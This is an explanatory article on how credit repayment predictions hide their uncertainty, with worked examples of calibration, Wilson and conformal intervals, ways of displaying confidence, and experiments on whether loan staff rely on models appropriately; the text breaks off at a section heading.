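# Overconfidence in Automated Repayment Predictions, and Whether Showing Their Uncertainty Corrects It

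## What a repayment prediction says and what it leaves out

A repayment prediction is a statistical model's estimate of whether a borrower will pay back a loan. Banks, shops and phone companies use them to decide which customers to accept and on what terms. The output may be a default probability (the predicted chance that the borrower fails to repay as agreed), a score in points, a band such as "good" or "acceptable", or just a recommendation to approve or refuse. Whatever the form, the reader usually gets a point estimate, a single value with no indication of how far off it could be.

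Customers who wanted a loan once went to the bank for an interview, and a credit manager then judged their reliability and risk of default (Gsenger and Strle, 2021, *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*). From the 1950s on, lenders moved more and more of that judgement to computers, which worked faster and let banks hire less skilled staff. Lenders replaced the manager's impression with a prediction based on how people with similar files had behaved in the recent past.

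### From past loans to a number

The comparison starts from a definition of default. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the international rules for banks that calculate their capital needs with their own risk models, a borrower has defaulted once a material payment is more than 90 days late or the bank thinks full repayment unlikely. The lender marks each of its old loans as defaulted or repaid. It then fits a model that relates those outcomes to what it knew about the borrowers, such as missed payments, existing debts and length of credit history. In a logistic regression, a standard method for this, the model adds up a weighted value for each characteristic and converts the sum *s* into a default probability *p*:

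*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A sum of −2.31 gives a 9% chance of default, and a sum of zero gives 50%. Banks under the Basel rules also group borrowers of similar risk and assign each group an average of its one-year default rates over at least five years. So a borrower's 9% may be her group's average, and it may cover the next twelve months rather than the life of the loan.

A score is often the same kind of sum on a scale that is easier to read. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now awards points on twelve criteria and adds them up to a total between 100 and 999. It says it dropped percentages for clarity. According to Expatica, a guide for people living abroad, a file without payment defaults earns up to 264 points, and the top band runs from 776 to 999. To produce a recommendation, the lender sets an approval line, the default probability above which it refuses. Each conversion loses information.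 With the line at 10%, applicants at 1% and at 9% both get the recommendation "approve".

The first person to read a repayment prediction is typically an underwriter, the employee who decides on loan applications. Larger loans may go to a credit committee. The Basel Committee wants the model's estimates to play an essential part in credit approval, but it also wants human judgement alongside them because scoring models generally use only some of the available information. It requires banks to track every override, which is a human decision that departs from the model.

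SCHUFA's new score is the first that the bureau shows in the same form to individuals and companies, although by its own count only about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched so far. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a selection of complaints from advice centres by the German consumer federation vzbv, describes one customer with more than €300,000 at hand and no debts who felt harmed by a score of 695. Others saw their label drop when the bureau changed systems, though their finances had stayed the same. The federation warns that its cases cannot show how common such complaints are, and none of them proves a score wrong. But a customer cannot tell from a score of 695 what share of people with that score default, and without that figure he can hardly judge whether he has a grievance.

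### Two uncertainties behind one 9%

An applicant with a predicted default probability of 9% will either repay or default. If the figure is right, about nine of every 100 applicants like her will default, and the lender cannot know in advance whether she will be one of them. The 9% already includes that uncertainty, so objecting that "she might still default" adds no information.

The other doubt is whether 9% is the right figure, since it could be 4% or 16%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard names for these two kinds of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from very little data. The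 50% forecast has more aleatoric uncertainty but less epistemic uncertainty.

If the applicant's 9% default probability is based on 100 past borrowers with files like hers, one more default among them would have raised it to 10%. If it is based on 10,000, one more default would have raised it to only 9.01%. The printed figure is 9% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much data supports it. *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* (2022) makes this point formally, stating that a single probability reflects no epistemic uncertainty and that a model must output a set or a distribution of probabilities to express any. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes an interval that widens when there is less data behind a score.

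The 9% can be wrong even if the lender has data on enough past borrowers. The lender may have picked a type of model that cannot capture how debts and income interact, or it may have trained the model in good years and be using it in a recession. The Basel rules state that estimates of default probability are likely to involve "unpredictable errors", and they require banks to add a margin of conservatism that grows with the likely range of error. This margin protects the bank's capital but does little for the underwriter, who might see 11% instead of the model's 9% but still sees only one number.

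The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than in the coin example. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that what looks like pure chance can shrink when the model gets a new piece of information about each case. If the applicant has a thin file, with one credit card and a short history, 9% can be exactly right for people with files like hers and still be a poor guide to her in particular, because a year of bank statements might change her estimate to 3% or 20%. An interval based only on the number of past borrowers would not include this uncertainty.

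The second uncertainty matters when a decision-maker can wait, decline to decide or find out more, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out is often possible. They also report a common Bayesian position, which is reasonable, that someone who must say yes or no on the spot needs only one probability, so the source of the doubt may be irrelevant. But an underwriter can ask for those bank statements. It helps her to know that a 9% estimate is shaky, because more information could settle that doubt, while no document will settle whether a well-estimated 9% risk comes true.

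### Calibration and ranking

A lender can check a prediction of a 9% chance of default only by looking at many borrowers. A model is calibrated if, at every level of predicted risk, the share of borrowers who default roughly matches the prediction. If it gives 1,000 borrowers a 9% chance of default, about 90 should default. Chance alone could easily make it 80 or 100, but 150 would mean that something is wrong with the model.

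A model can be calibrated even if its prediction is wrong for every borrower. If half of those 1,000 borrowers have a 3% risk of default and the other half 15%, about 90 will still default and the model will pass the check. Calibration also differs from the ability to rank borrowers by risk. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. If all of a calibrated model's default probabilities are halved, the AUC stays the same because the order of the borrowers hasn't changed, but the lender will expect only half the defaults that occur.

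Thin credit files make scores worse at ranking borrowers by risk. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised US consumers to property records and marketing data, and tested how well a widely used credit score at the time of a mortgage application predicted later default. Measured by AUC, the score did 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Differences in the files, such as few loans or few years of history, explained roughly half of the gap, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that some of the rest reflects borrowers whose defaults are inherently harder to predict. A better algorithm would therefore not fix much of the gap, and the score does not show whether a predicted 9% chance of default is noisy or reliable.

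### Overconfident models and overconfident readers

People use "overconfidence" for different faults. A model is overconfident when its probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. For example, 5% of the borrowers it gives a 2% chance of default might default, and only 45% of those it gives a 60% chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a neural network can mislabel a photograph with more than 80% certainty, though this is not evidence of how often credit models are overconfident. Overconfidence of this kind is a failure of calibration and has to be corrected in the model. Showing an interval may not help, because a badly fitted model can also produce intervals that are too narrow.

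A reader can also trust a model more than its quality warrants. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, it is a mistake to treat "9%, so approve" as settled. Gsenger and Strle call this overtrust, and cite a study by Schäufele in which staff who worked with credit scores saw no reason to question them, although they could have filed an objection. Gsenger and Strle interpret this as a sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. It may be, but leaving the scores alone would be sensible if they were good, and Gsenger and Strle do not report how good they were.

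An underwriter can also be overconfident in her own judgement. After twenty years in the job, she may be sure that she can spot a bad borrower, and so override a model that does it better. A confidence display (any way of showing how sure the model is) could conceivably make this worse, because she could use an interval from 4% to 16% as an excuse to follow her instinct.

### Trust, reliance and what counts as too much

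Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate how far they believe a model, and reliance by checking how far people's decisions follow it. An underwriter may rate a model three out of seven for trust and still accept all of its approvals, because an override means paperwork. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the experiments on this distinction and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Seven studies reported that attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect, and six reported no explicit effect.

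Over-reliance means following the model where a well-informed decision-maker would not, and under-reliance means departing from it where such a person would follow it. Neither is easy to observe. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that agreement alone does not show reliance, because a person may have reached the same view unaided. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision first, then show the model's advice and ask again. Even then, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers can infer nothing about reliance from cases where the first decision already matched the advice.

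It is harder to say when following the model was a mistake. Experimenters commonly define over-reliance as accepting advice that turned out to be wrong, a definition that works poorly in lending. If the applicant with a 9% predicted risk of default does default, the prediction may still have been right, since nine in 100 such borrowers should default, and approving her may still have been the best decision available. Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson had to look at how rejected mortgage applicants handled other debts, such as car loans.

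Suppose an underwriter and a model disagree on 100 old applications with known outcomes. The model is right on 70 and the underwriter on 30, nothing in the files shows which are which, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The best policy is to follow the model every time, which gives 70 correct decisions. The usual count would still record 30 cases of over-reliance, one for each time the model was wrong. An underwriter who followed the model on a random half of the applications would get only 50 right on average, but the count would record only about 15 cases.

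Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published work, where teams of people and models did worse than the model alone (which suggests too little reliance) while researchers blamed the loss mainly on people accepting bad advice. Their remedy is to define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model:

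γ = Pr(final decision = model's advice | model's advice ≠ person's own first decision)

Guo and colleagues then compare γ with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose from the same information. A person over-relies on the model if her γ is above that level and under-relies if it is below. In the example, the rational level is 100% and the underwriter's is 50%, so she under-relies. A person can also follow the model as often as she should but on the wrong applications, and Guo and colleagues count that loss separately. They measure both losses in payoff, because the choice between the model's prediction and the person's own judgment hardly matters when both are equally poor.

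Participants' decisions can be fairly judged against the best decision only if they had enough information to identify it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of carrying an umbrella when the forecast is uncertain, which isn't an error just because the afternoon stays dry. In a loan experiment, participants would need to know what a repaid loan earns, what a default costs, and enough about the applicant to work out how likely a default is. Hullman and colleagues judged that only 10 of 39 studies claiming to have found flaws in people's decisions with AI predictions had supplied enough information to support the claim.

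A person can make a bad decision by starting from a wrong idea of how common defaults are, misreading the display, combining the two badly, or choosing the wrong action despite believing the right probability. An interval around the predicted 9% chance of default might correct a misreading, but it can't help someone who has no idea what a default costs.

The effects of showing uncertainty on trust, reliance, decision quality and loan outcomes need to be assessed separately. An underwriter who sees "9%, probably between 4% and 16%" may report less trust in the model than one who sees "9%", or follow it less often, without making better decisions by the benchmark. Better decisions in an experiment also don't establish that a lender will lose less money or that fewer borrowers will end up with loans they cannot repay.

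## Two applicants with the same predicted risk: computing and showing the uncertainty

Ana and Ben apply for the same loan, and the lender's model gives each of them a 9% chance of default. Ana's figure comes from 100 past borrowers with files like hers, 9 of whom defaulted. Ben's comes from 1,000 past borrowers with files like his, 90 of whom defaulted.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out how far such a default rate could be off. It needs only the number of borrowers *n* and the share *p* who defaulted:

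( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Setting *z* to 1.96 gives a 95% interval. If the lender did this for many groups of borrowers, about 95% of the intervals would contain the group's true default rate. Ana's interval runs from 4.8% to 16.2% and Ben's from 7.4% to 10.9%. A simpler textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable when defaults are rare. If none of 20 borrowers had defaulted, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%.

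### When the difference matters to the lender

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender €800 and a default loses it €6,000. At a default probability *p*, the expected profit is 800(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, or 800 − 6,800*p*. This is zero when *p* is 800/6,800, about 11.8%, which is the approval line. At 9%, the expected profit is €188 for both Ana and Ben. A risk-neutral lender, which cares only about expected profit, should approve both if its only options are to approve or reject. Ana's true risk may be higher or lower than 9%, but because profit falls in a straight line as risk rises, the effects on expected profit cancel out.

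The chances that the true risk is higher or lower than 9% cancel out only if the 9% is already an average over everything the lender thinks possible. *An Information-Geometric Framework for Bayesian Credit Risk Monitoring* (2026) treats default probability as a summary of what the bank knows, and points out that doubt about a borrower can change the figure itself. If a logistic regression gets its 9% from a sum of −2.31, but the lender thinks the sum is equally likely to be −1.31 or −3.31, the default probability is either 21.2% or 3.5%. The average is about 12.4%, so the lender should refuse. A model that uses only the middle value of the sum would report 9% and approve.

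Suppose the lender can pay €50 to check an applicant's true risk before deciding, and that Ana's is either 5% or 16%, with a 7 in 11 chance of 5% so that the average stays at 9%. The lender would approve her at 5%, for an expected profit of €460, and refuse her at 16%, where it would expect to lose €288. With the check, its expected profit is therefore 7/11 × 460 − 50, or about €243, compared with €188 from approving her unchecked. Every default rate in Ben's interval is below the approval line, so the lender would approve him whatever it learned, and the €50 would be wasted.

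*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as the amount by which it lowers a perfectly rational decision-maker's expected loss. By that measure, the check on Ana is worth about €105 before its cost. This estimate is generous because it puts all the probability near the two ends of her interval. If the probability is spread over the interval as the data on the 100 past borrowers suggest, most of it falls below the approval line, and knowing her group's true rate is worth only €20 to €30. The lender should then pay €10 for the check but not €50. For Ben, the same calculation gives well under €1.

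The value of a check also depends on what it reveals. The Wilson interval measures uncertainty about the default rate of a whole group, so a wide interval is a reason to look for more data on similar borrowers, which the lender could buy from a credit bureau. Bank statements help distinguish borrowers within the group, so they can be worth requesting even when the interval is narrow. If statements were equally likely to show that Ben's risk is 3% or 15%, requesting them at a cost of €50 would raise the expected profit from €188 to €248.

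A lender that can't afford a large loss has a further reason to distinguish Ana from Ben. If it approves 500 people like Ana and their true default rate is 16%, it should expect to lose €144,000. Approving 500 people like Ben would still make a profit of about €29,000, even if their true default rate were at the top of his interval.

### Correcting the number itself

Before anyone puts an interval around 9%, the lender should check how well calibrated the model is. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The lender sorts borrowers into bins by predicted risk, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual default rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of borrowers:

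ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | default rate in bin *b* − average prediction in bin *b* |

Suppose a model predicted a 2% default risk for each of 900 borrowers, and 5% of them defaulted. It predicted a 60% risk for each of another 100, and 45% of them defaulted. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.042, so the predictions differed from the actual default rates by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

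Recalibration converts the model's output into a better probability, using borrowers the model was not fitted to. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve, 1 / (1 + exp(*Af* + *B*)), where *f* is the model's raw score and *A* and *B* are chosen to fit the observed outcomes best. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. If four equal groups, ordered from lowest to highest predicted risk, had default rates of 4%, 9%, 7% and 15%, the method would merge the middle two, which are in the wrong order, and give both 8%. Isotonic regression can follow any shape of error but needs more data than Platt scaling. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, put the minimum at about 200 cases.

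In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression on a neural network that predicts loan defaults. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.064 to 0.025 with Platt scaling and to 0.006 with isotonic regression. The share of correct yes/no predictions stayed at about 80%, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to recalibrate, even though the original probabilities were off by more than six percentage points on average.

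When defaults are rare, a model can also have a low ECE despite fitting badly. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for borrowers with thin files, barely above the 0.024 for all borrowers, and concludes that the model remains well calibrated for them. But only 2.4% of the thin-file group were positive cases (presumably defaults), against 14.1% overall. A model that predicted 0% for every borrower in that group would have had a lower ECE there, 0.024.

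Recalibration might show that Ana's and Ben's 9% should have been 11%. It would still give them the same number, because it uses only the model's score, not the number of similar borrowers that score is based on.

### Putting an interval around it

The lender can use the Wilson interval for Ana and Ben because it can count borrowers with files like theirs. When a model weighs thirty characteristics, hardly any borrowers have identical files, so statisticians instead estimate how much the prediction would change if the data had been slightly different.

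The bootstrap does this by refitting the model many times. Each time, the lender draws a new list of borrowers at random from the old one, allowing repeats, refits the model and records its prediction for Ana. After a thousand rounds, the lender drops the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the predictions. If the model simply predicted the default rate among Ana's 100 predecessors, the remaining predictions would range from 4% to 15%, close to the Wilson interval. An ensemble usually takes less computation. The lender trains several models on the same data, with different methods or starting points, and measures how much their predictions differ. Agreement among the models can mislead, though, because models that all lack data on rent will all miss the added risk when a borrower's rent has just doubled.

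A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible default rates and gives more weight to those that fit the observed repayments. The lender can use the resulting distribution to find an interval or, more usefully, the probability that an applicant's risk is below the approval line. For a simple count of *D* defaults among *N* borrowers, a commonly used neutral starting point gives a beta distribution with parameters *D* + ½ and *N* − *D* + ½. The probability of being below the line is about 80% for Ana and more than 99% for Ben.

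Large banks in the euro area already calculate something close to this. Under the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), a bank reports how many customers each rating grade had, how many of them defaulted, and a test result from that same beta distribution, which is the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the bank's estimate. If a grade with a predicted 9% had 15 defaults among 100 customers, that probability would be only 2% or 3%, a sign that the estimate is too low. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) still require large banks to report validation results for all their approved internal models, so a bank that wanted to show underwriters an interval for each grade would already have the counts.

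Intervals in credit research often don't describe the uncertainty in an individual applicant's prediction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), for example, puts Wilson intervals around a credit model's overall results, such as the share of defaulters it catches. These intervals show how precisely the researchers know the model's average performance, so they don't help distinguish Ana from Ben.

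Even methods that produce an interval for each applicant can measure different things. Venn-Abers prediction, which the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes for medical signals, runs isotonic regression twice, once as if the new person had defaulted and once as if she had repaid. If Ana's 100 predecessors form a single step of the isotonic curve, she gets 10/101 and 9/101, so her interval runs from 8.9% to 9.9%. This interval shows how much one more borrower could change the estimate, which is far less than the estimate could be wrong by. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) trains an additional model to reproduce a classifier's probabilities and builds an interval from that model's errors. A narrow interval then means the classifier's probabilities are easy to reproduce, which could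 be true even if they were wrong.

Lenders generally have no direct way to check whether an applicant's interval contains her true risk. As *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) explains, nobody observes a person's true event probability outside simulations. Researchers can still test whether wide intervals go with mistakes. In *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), false alarms tended to have wider intervals than correctly flagged frauds. That is encouraging, but card fraud is a different problem from lending, and a model can have wide intervals on its mistakes and still get their widths wrong.

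### Why "repay or default" says so little

Unlike the interval methods, conformal prediction guarantees that the set of possible outcomes it produces will, on average, contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. In the common version, which Hullman and colleagues describe, the lender takes past borrowers whose data were not used to train the model and scores each as one minus the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. The lender then finds the level that 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size. For a new applicant, the set includes every outcome whose score is at or below that level.

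With a yes/no outcome, few sets are possible. If all past borrowers had a predicted risk of 9%, and 9% of them defaulted, those who repaid have a score of 0.09 and those who defaulted have 0.91. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is 0.09, so every applicant gets the set "repay". This meets the guarantee because 91% do repay, but the set is wrong for every defaulter. For a 95% guarantee, the cut-off is 0.91, and every applicant gets "repay or default". Ana and Ben get the same set in both cases because the score depends only on the predicted risk, which is 9% for both.

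Singh and colleagues measured this problem on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, 22% of whom had defaulted. Standard sets with a 90% target contained the true outcome for only 57.7% of the defaulters. Setting separate cut-offs for defaulters and for those who repaid raised the figure to 90.3%. The drawback is that separate cut-offs would again produce "repay or default" for everybody in the 9% example.

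A loan officer who sees "repay or default" learns nothing new about the applicant. More generally, Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't show how likely each of its outcomes is, while a calibrated probability is all a rational decision-maker needs if she has no information beyond what the model uses. They describe several ways people might use a set, and some of these are harmful in lending. An officer who gives each outcome in the set an equal chance would put Ana's risk at 50%, expect to lose €2,600 and refuse her. An officer who guards against the worst outcome would also refuse her, along with everyone else whose set includes "default". Hullman and colleagues also warn that researchers sometimes present conformal sets as measures of uncertainty about individual cases. The 90% is an average over many applicants and can be much too high for some kinds of file.

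The sets may be more useful for sorting cases. Singh and colleagues let the computer decide when the set had one outcome and sent all other cases to a person. On the Taiwanese data, with a review priced at half the cost of wrongly refusing a good borrower, this reduced the expected cost by 13.6% compared with an approval line alone. But in their main cost formula, the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who could foresee whether Ana will default would raise the expected profit on her from €188 to €728, before the cost of the review. One who could only discover whether her risk is 5% or 16% would raise it to €293. Singh and colleagues also simulated reviewers who make mistakes and still found savings at error rates up to 18%. But their formula treats mistakes as equally likely for good and bad borrowers, while an underwriter who approves nearly everyone will make nearly all her mistakes on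 people who default.

### What the lender never saw

All these methods use repayment data only from people who got a loan. Suppose 150 people with files like Ana's had applied, and an underwriter turned down 50 because they made a poor impression at the interview. The model has no data on these impressions. If 20% of those 50 would have defaulted, the default rate for such files would be 19 in 150, or 12.7%, which is too high for the lender to approve on the file alone. Ana's interval includes 12.7%. If Ben's 1,000 borrowers had been selected in the same way from 1,500 applicants, the true rate would also be 12.7%, but his interval stops at 10.9%, so the larger sample would make the lender more confident in an estimate that is too low.

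*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) warns that treating all refusals as "dodged bullets", as if everyone refused would have defaulted, introduces bias. In Ana's case, this assumption would put the default rate at 39%, while assuming that all 50 refused applicants would have repaid would put it at 6%. Only outcomes for such applicants can narrow that range. A lender can look at rejected applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, or approve some people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

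*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* proposes using intervals for this kind of experiment, as in the upper confidence bound algorithm, which picks the option with the best result still consistent with the data. If the lender had money for only one loan, the algorithm would choose Ana, because her risk could be as low as 4.8% and Ben's only as low as 7.4%. The expected profit is the same for both loans, but the lender learns more from lending to Ana. Most people would instead take a wide interval as a reason for caution.

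The economy can also change after the lender has collected its data. If a recession doubled everyone's odds of default, a 9% risk would become 16.5%. That is outside Ben's interval and just outside Ana's, and the lender would lose an average of €323 on each loan. The Wilson interval and the ECB's test both treat borrowers as independent, but they aren't when fifty of them lose their jobs in the same factory closure. The conformal guarantee holds only if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the statistics. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that adjust for known changes or respond to recent errors, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted.

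Lenders in new markets face the same difficulty from the start. For *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi spent nine months with credit-scoring firms in Nairobi. A start-up they call Moonshot built its first model on the assumption that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay small loans. One employee recalled that only about 20% of the loans were repaid, because wealthier customers borrowed from several lenders and didn't mind the small penalties. An interval around that model's predictions would have relied on the same assumption. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told the researchers that his team now updates its models of existing customers every month.

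### Seven ways to show the 9%

The table gives one version of each confidence display for Ana and Ben.

| Display | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 9% | 9% |
| Interval | 4.8% to 16.2% | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Frequency | 9 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted | 90 of 1,000 similar borrowers defaulted |
| Dot plot with 20 dots | 4 dots above the approval line | No dots above the approval line |
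| Verbal label | "Low risk, limited data" | "Low risk" |
| Three-way band | Review | Approve |
| Referral | An underwriter decides | The computer decides |

A **percentage** is compact and can be used directly in the approval-line arithmetic, but it doesn't show the difference between the two applicants. If the software reverses it and prints "approve, 91% confident", staff could easily mistake the 91% chance that the applicant repays for the chance that approval is the right decision, which is about 80% for Ana and over 99% for Ben. A customer who reads "9%" may wonder whether that is good, because she has no way of knowing where the approval line is.

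An **interval** shows the difference if the screen also gives its level. Ana's 50% interval runs from 7.3% to 11.1%, almost the same as Ben's 95% interval, so an underwriter who compared the two without seeing their levels would think the lender knew as much about her as about him. Staff may also read the ends as a best and a worst case, or treat all values in between as equally likely. Ana might take "4.8% to 16.2%" to mean that her behaviour is erratic, when the range is wide because the lender has seen few people like her.

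A frequency such as "9 of 100" shows how much data there is without any statistics. That advantage disappears if the software converts every figure to a number out of 100, as a designer might do for consistency. If the software keeps the original numbers, some readers will notice the 90 defaults more than the 1,000 borrowers and think Ben is the greater risk. Customers can also fairly object to the word "similar", since two people with the same file may have little else in common.

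In a **dot plot**, each of the 20 dots stands for a 5% chance that the true default rate lies at that point on the scale. Underwriters can count the dots beyond the approval line instead of estimating an area under a curve. But they may mistake the dots for people. An underwriter who reads the four dots beyond the line in Ana's plot as four defaulters out of 20 will put her risk of default at 20%.

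**Verbal labels** are easy to read but imprecise, because "low risk" might mean 2% to one underwriter and 10% to another. Adding "limited data" helps only if people understand that it describes the lender's records. Staff in a hurry may count it against the applicant, and a customer who reads "low confidence" could well think the bank has no confidence in her. Labels also depend on where the lender draws the boundaries between them. SCHUFA's customers saw their labels drop for this reason, though their finances had not changed.

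A **three-way band** works better if the lender reviews only applicants whose interval crosses the approval line. Ana then goes to review and Ben is approved, which matches the arithmetic when a cheap check is available. If the lender instead reviews everyone between 8% and 15%, it reviews both applicants and wastes money on Ben. The result still depends on the level of the interval, because Ana's 50% interval lies wholly below the line and would not send her to review. Staff who mostly see reviews end in refusal may also start to read "review" as "probably refuse".

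With a **referral**, the computer makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to an underwriter. This makes sense if she can learn something new. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability calibrated on the model's data may be wrong for someone who knows more, such as an underwriter who has heard that Ana's employer is closing. Without new information, she can only guess again from the same file. Referrals also take time, and in Singh and colleagues' benchmark of 15 datasets, the most cautious rule sent 72% of cases to a person. Groups with thin records may be referred most often, a problem that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines as possible discrimination. Ana may hear only that her application "needs a closer look" and assume she has done something wrong.

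Some lenders express their doubt in the size of the loan. Moonshot stopped sorting applicants into those who would default and those who wouldn't, and began to adjust the amount it lent. An employee gave the example of two people who could each afford 20,000 shillings, one of whom had something worrying in his past. He would get a smaller credit line at first and work his way up to 20,000 by repaying. For a risk-neutral lender, a smaller loan to Ana makes sense only if the lender learns something from her repayment or if repaying leads her to borrow again, because a loan a quarter of the size earns a quarter of the expected profit. The customer sees only the amount. He may take a low limit as a judgement on his income, or conclude that he can raise it by moving money in and out of his account, as some customers of a large Kenyan bank did until the bank capped the effect.

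## Why people over-trust a single number: three experiments on loans

A lender that shows its staff only the figure 9% for both Ana and Ben relies on them to judge how far to trust it. Three experiments, published in 2019, 2021 and 2022, give evidence on whether people can do this. All three were run online with lay participants and used real loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with private lenders and published anonymised records of who repaid.

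### Can people tell how good the model is?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 732 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict loan defaults. Each participant read short profiles of 40 applicants, drawn at random from 300 loans, 26% of which had ended in default. For each applicant, they chose a default probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. The profiles gave the same seven facts that the prediction model used, such as income, credit score and interest rate, so participants had no extra information about the applicants. The model ranked borrowers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71.

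Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to five cents per prediction. The bonus was five cents multiplied by a score, in which the outcome is 1 if the applicant defaulted and 0 if she repaid:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

A prediction of a 20% risk of default scores 0.96 if the applicant repays and 0.36 if she defaults. This scoring rule rewards honest estimates. If an applicant's risk is 20%, predicting 20% scores 0.84 on average and predicting 0% scores 0.80.

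Green and Chen assigned each person at random to one of six conditions.

| Condition | What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The profile | 0.757 |
| Prediction | The profile and the model's default probability | 0.802 |
| Pre-filled answer | The same, with the model's figure already selected | No significant difference from "Prediction" |
| Own estimate first | The profile, then the model's figure and a chance to revise | 0.813 |
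| Explanation | The prediction and the facts that raised or lowered it | No significant difference from "Prediction" |
| Feedback | The prediction, then whether the applicant had defaulted | 0.779 |

The model's predictions scored 0.823 on average. Someone who ignored every profile and answered 30% each time would have averaged about 0.806, slightly better than people who saw the model's prediction. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.75, so people without the model gained almost nothing from reading the profiles. They probably did poorly in large part because they did not know how common default is.

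Since participants had no information of their own, they would have done best by copying the model. They scored lower than it did, so by Guo and colleagues' benchmark they relied on it too little. Groups that matched the model's figure more often also tended to score higher, although for loans this link was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people follow a model too much on average. Its more important results concern whether people know when to follow it.

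At the end, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5, averaging 3.2. More confident people did not predict better in any condition with a model, and they predicted worse in two of them, "Pre-filled answer" and "Own estimate first". Participants also rated the model's accuracy, at 3.3 on average. Because each person saw a different 40 applicants, the model did better for some people than for others. Their ratings did not reflect this, and in the same two conditions people rated the model higher when it had done worse.

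Green and Chen then checked whether people leaned on the model more when its prediction was better. They measured its influence on each answer as

influence = (answer − average answer without the model) / (model's prediction − average answer without the model)

If people without the model estimate 40% for an applicant, the model predicts 20%, and a participant answers 25%, the model's influence is 0.75. For loans, influence rose with the quality of the prediction only in the "Explanation" condition. The paper's abstract overlooks this exception when it says that people failed to adjust their reliance under all conditions. The exception may well be due to chance, however. In a parallel experiment, 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release, and those who saw explanations relied on the model less when it was right.

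These tests are harder on participants than they look. Only the feedback group learned during the task who had defaulted, so most participants had little basis for rating the model. Luck also affects the model's record on 40 loans. For predictions near the average default rate, its average score would typically vary by about 0.03 from one set of applicants to the next, which is more than the gap between the model and the people who saw its predictions. The test of reliance also counts a sound prediction of a 20% default risk as a poor one whenever the applicant defaults. The fairest evidence comes from the 113 people in the feedback group, who saw all 40 outcomes and whose ratings of the model were still unrelated to how well it had done.

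The result on confidence matters most for lenders. A rule that lets underwriters override the model when they feel sure relies on confidence being a sign of accuracy, but among these participants higher confidence did not mean higher accuracy.

### How a better prediction can lead to a different policy

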